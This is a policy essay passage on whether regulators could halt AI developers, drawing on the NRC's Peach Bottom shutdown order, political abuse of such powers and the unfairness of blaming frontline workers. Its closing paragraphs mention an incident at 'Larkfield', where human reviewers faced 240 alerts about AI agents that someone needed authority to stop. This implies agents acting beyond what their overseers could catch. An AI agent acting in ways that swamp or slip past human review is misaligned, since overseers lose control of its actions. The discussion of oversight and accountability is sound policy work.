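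Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. His objection is particularly serious for halts, because large companies that controlled the body deciding when a developer was badly run could use it to stop a smaller competitor. INPO's founders had less reason to do this, because most utilities served their own territories. An industry body could inspect developers and report its findings, but a public authority should decide whether to halt one.

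### Vague standards, political abuse and scapegoats

A company could fairly complain that "poor safety culture" is too vague a reason to stop its business. The Peach Bottom order avoided this problem by citing specific breaches.

A regulator could follow the same approach with AI and leave the word "culture" out of the order. It would still have to judge how many breaches are too many and what a manager should have known. The NRC's milder treatment of the sleeping guards in 2007 shows how differently one agency can respond to similar conduct. Published criteria would help if the regulator adopted them before its first case, which the NRC did not do.

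The danger of political abuse is harder to address. A president could use the power to punish a developer that had criticized him, or protect a badly run one that supported him. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits because he does not want a regulator under White House control. Even a multi-member commission like the NRC may not be safe from this pressure. Allison Macfarlane, who led the NRC under President Obama, told ProPublica that it "is no longer an independent regulator". More than 400 people have left the agency since January 2025.

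The best protection is to make an unjustified halt difficult to defend. An order could expire after a few weeks unless a court or an independent panel renewed it. The regulator could be required to publish its evidence, except for real secrets, and to let the company challenge it quickly. At Peach Bottom the order took effect before the company could contest it. That was reasonable for a reactor, but it gives a hostile official a dangerous amount of power. These limits would do less to prevent favouritism, because a court can review an order more easily than a decision to do nothing. Whistleblowers and published inspection reports would at least make such a decision more embarrassing.

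Workers may worry most about being blamed for their managers' decisions. The Los Angeles Times reported that the fines on Peach Bottom's operators were the first the NRC had ever proposed for individual operators. No executive received a similar fine, although the company's leaders lost their positions. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies to AI the engineering principle that operator error is a product of the operator's environment. On that view, punishing Larkfield's reviewers would achieve little, because their replacements would face the same 240 alerts.

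The shutdown order is a better model than the fines. In it, the regulator stopped the company's reactors and found fault at every level of the plant's management. A similar order against an AI developer could require the company to show who set the reviewers' workload, who saw the warnings and who had the authority to stop the agents. Individual penalties would still make sense for anyone, from reviewer to chief executive, who falsified records or deliberately hid an incident.
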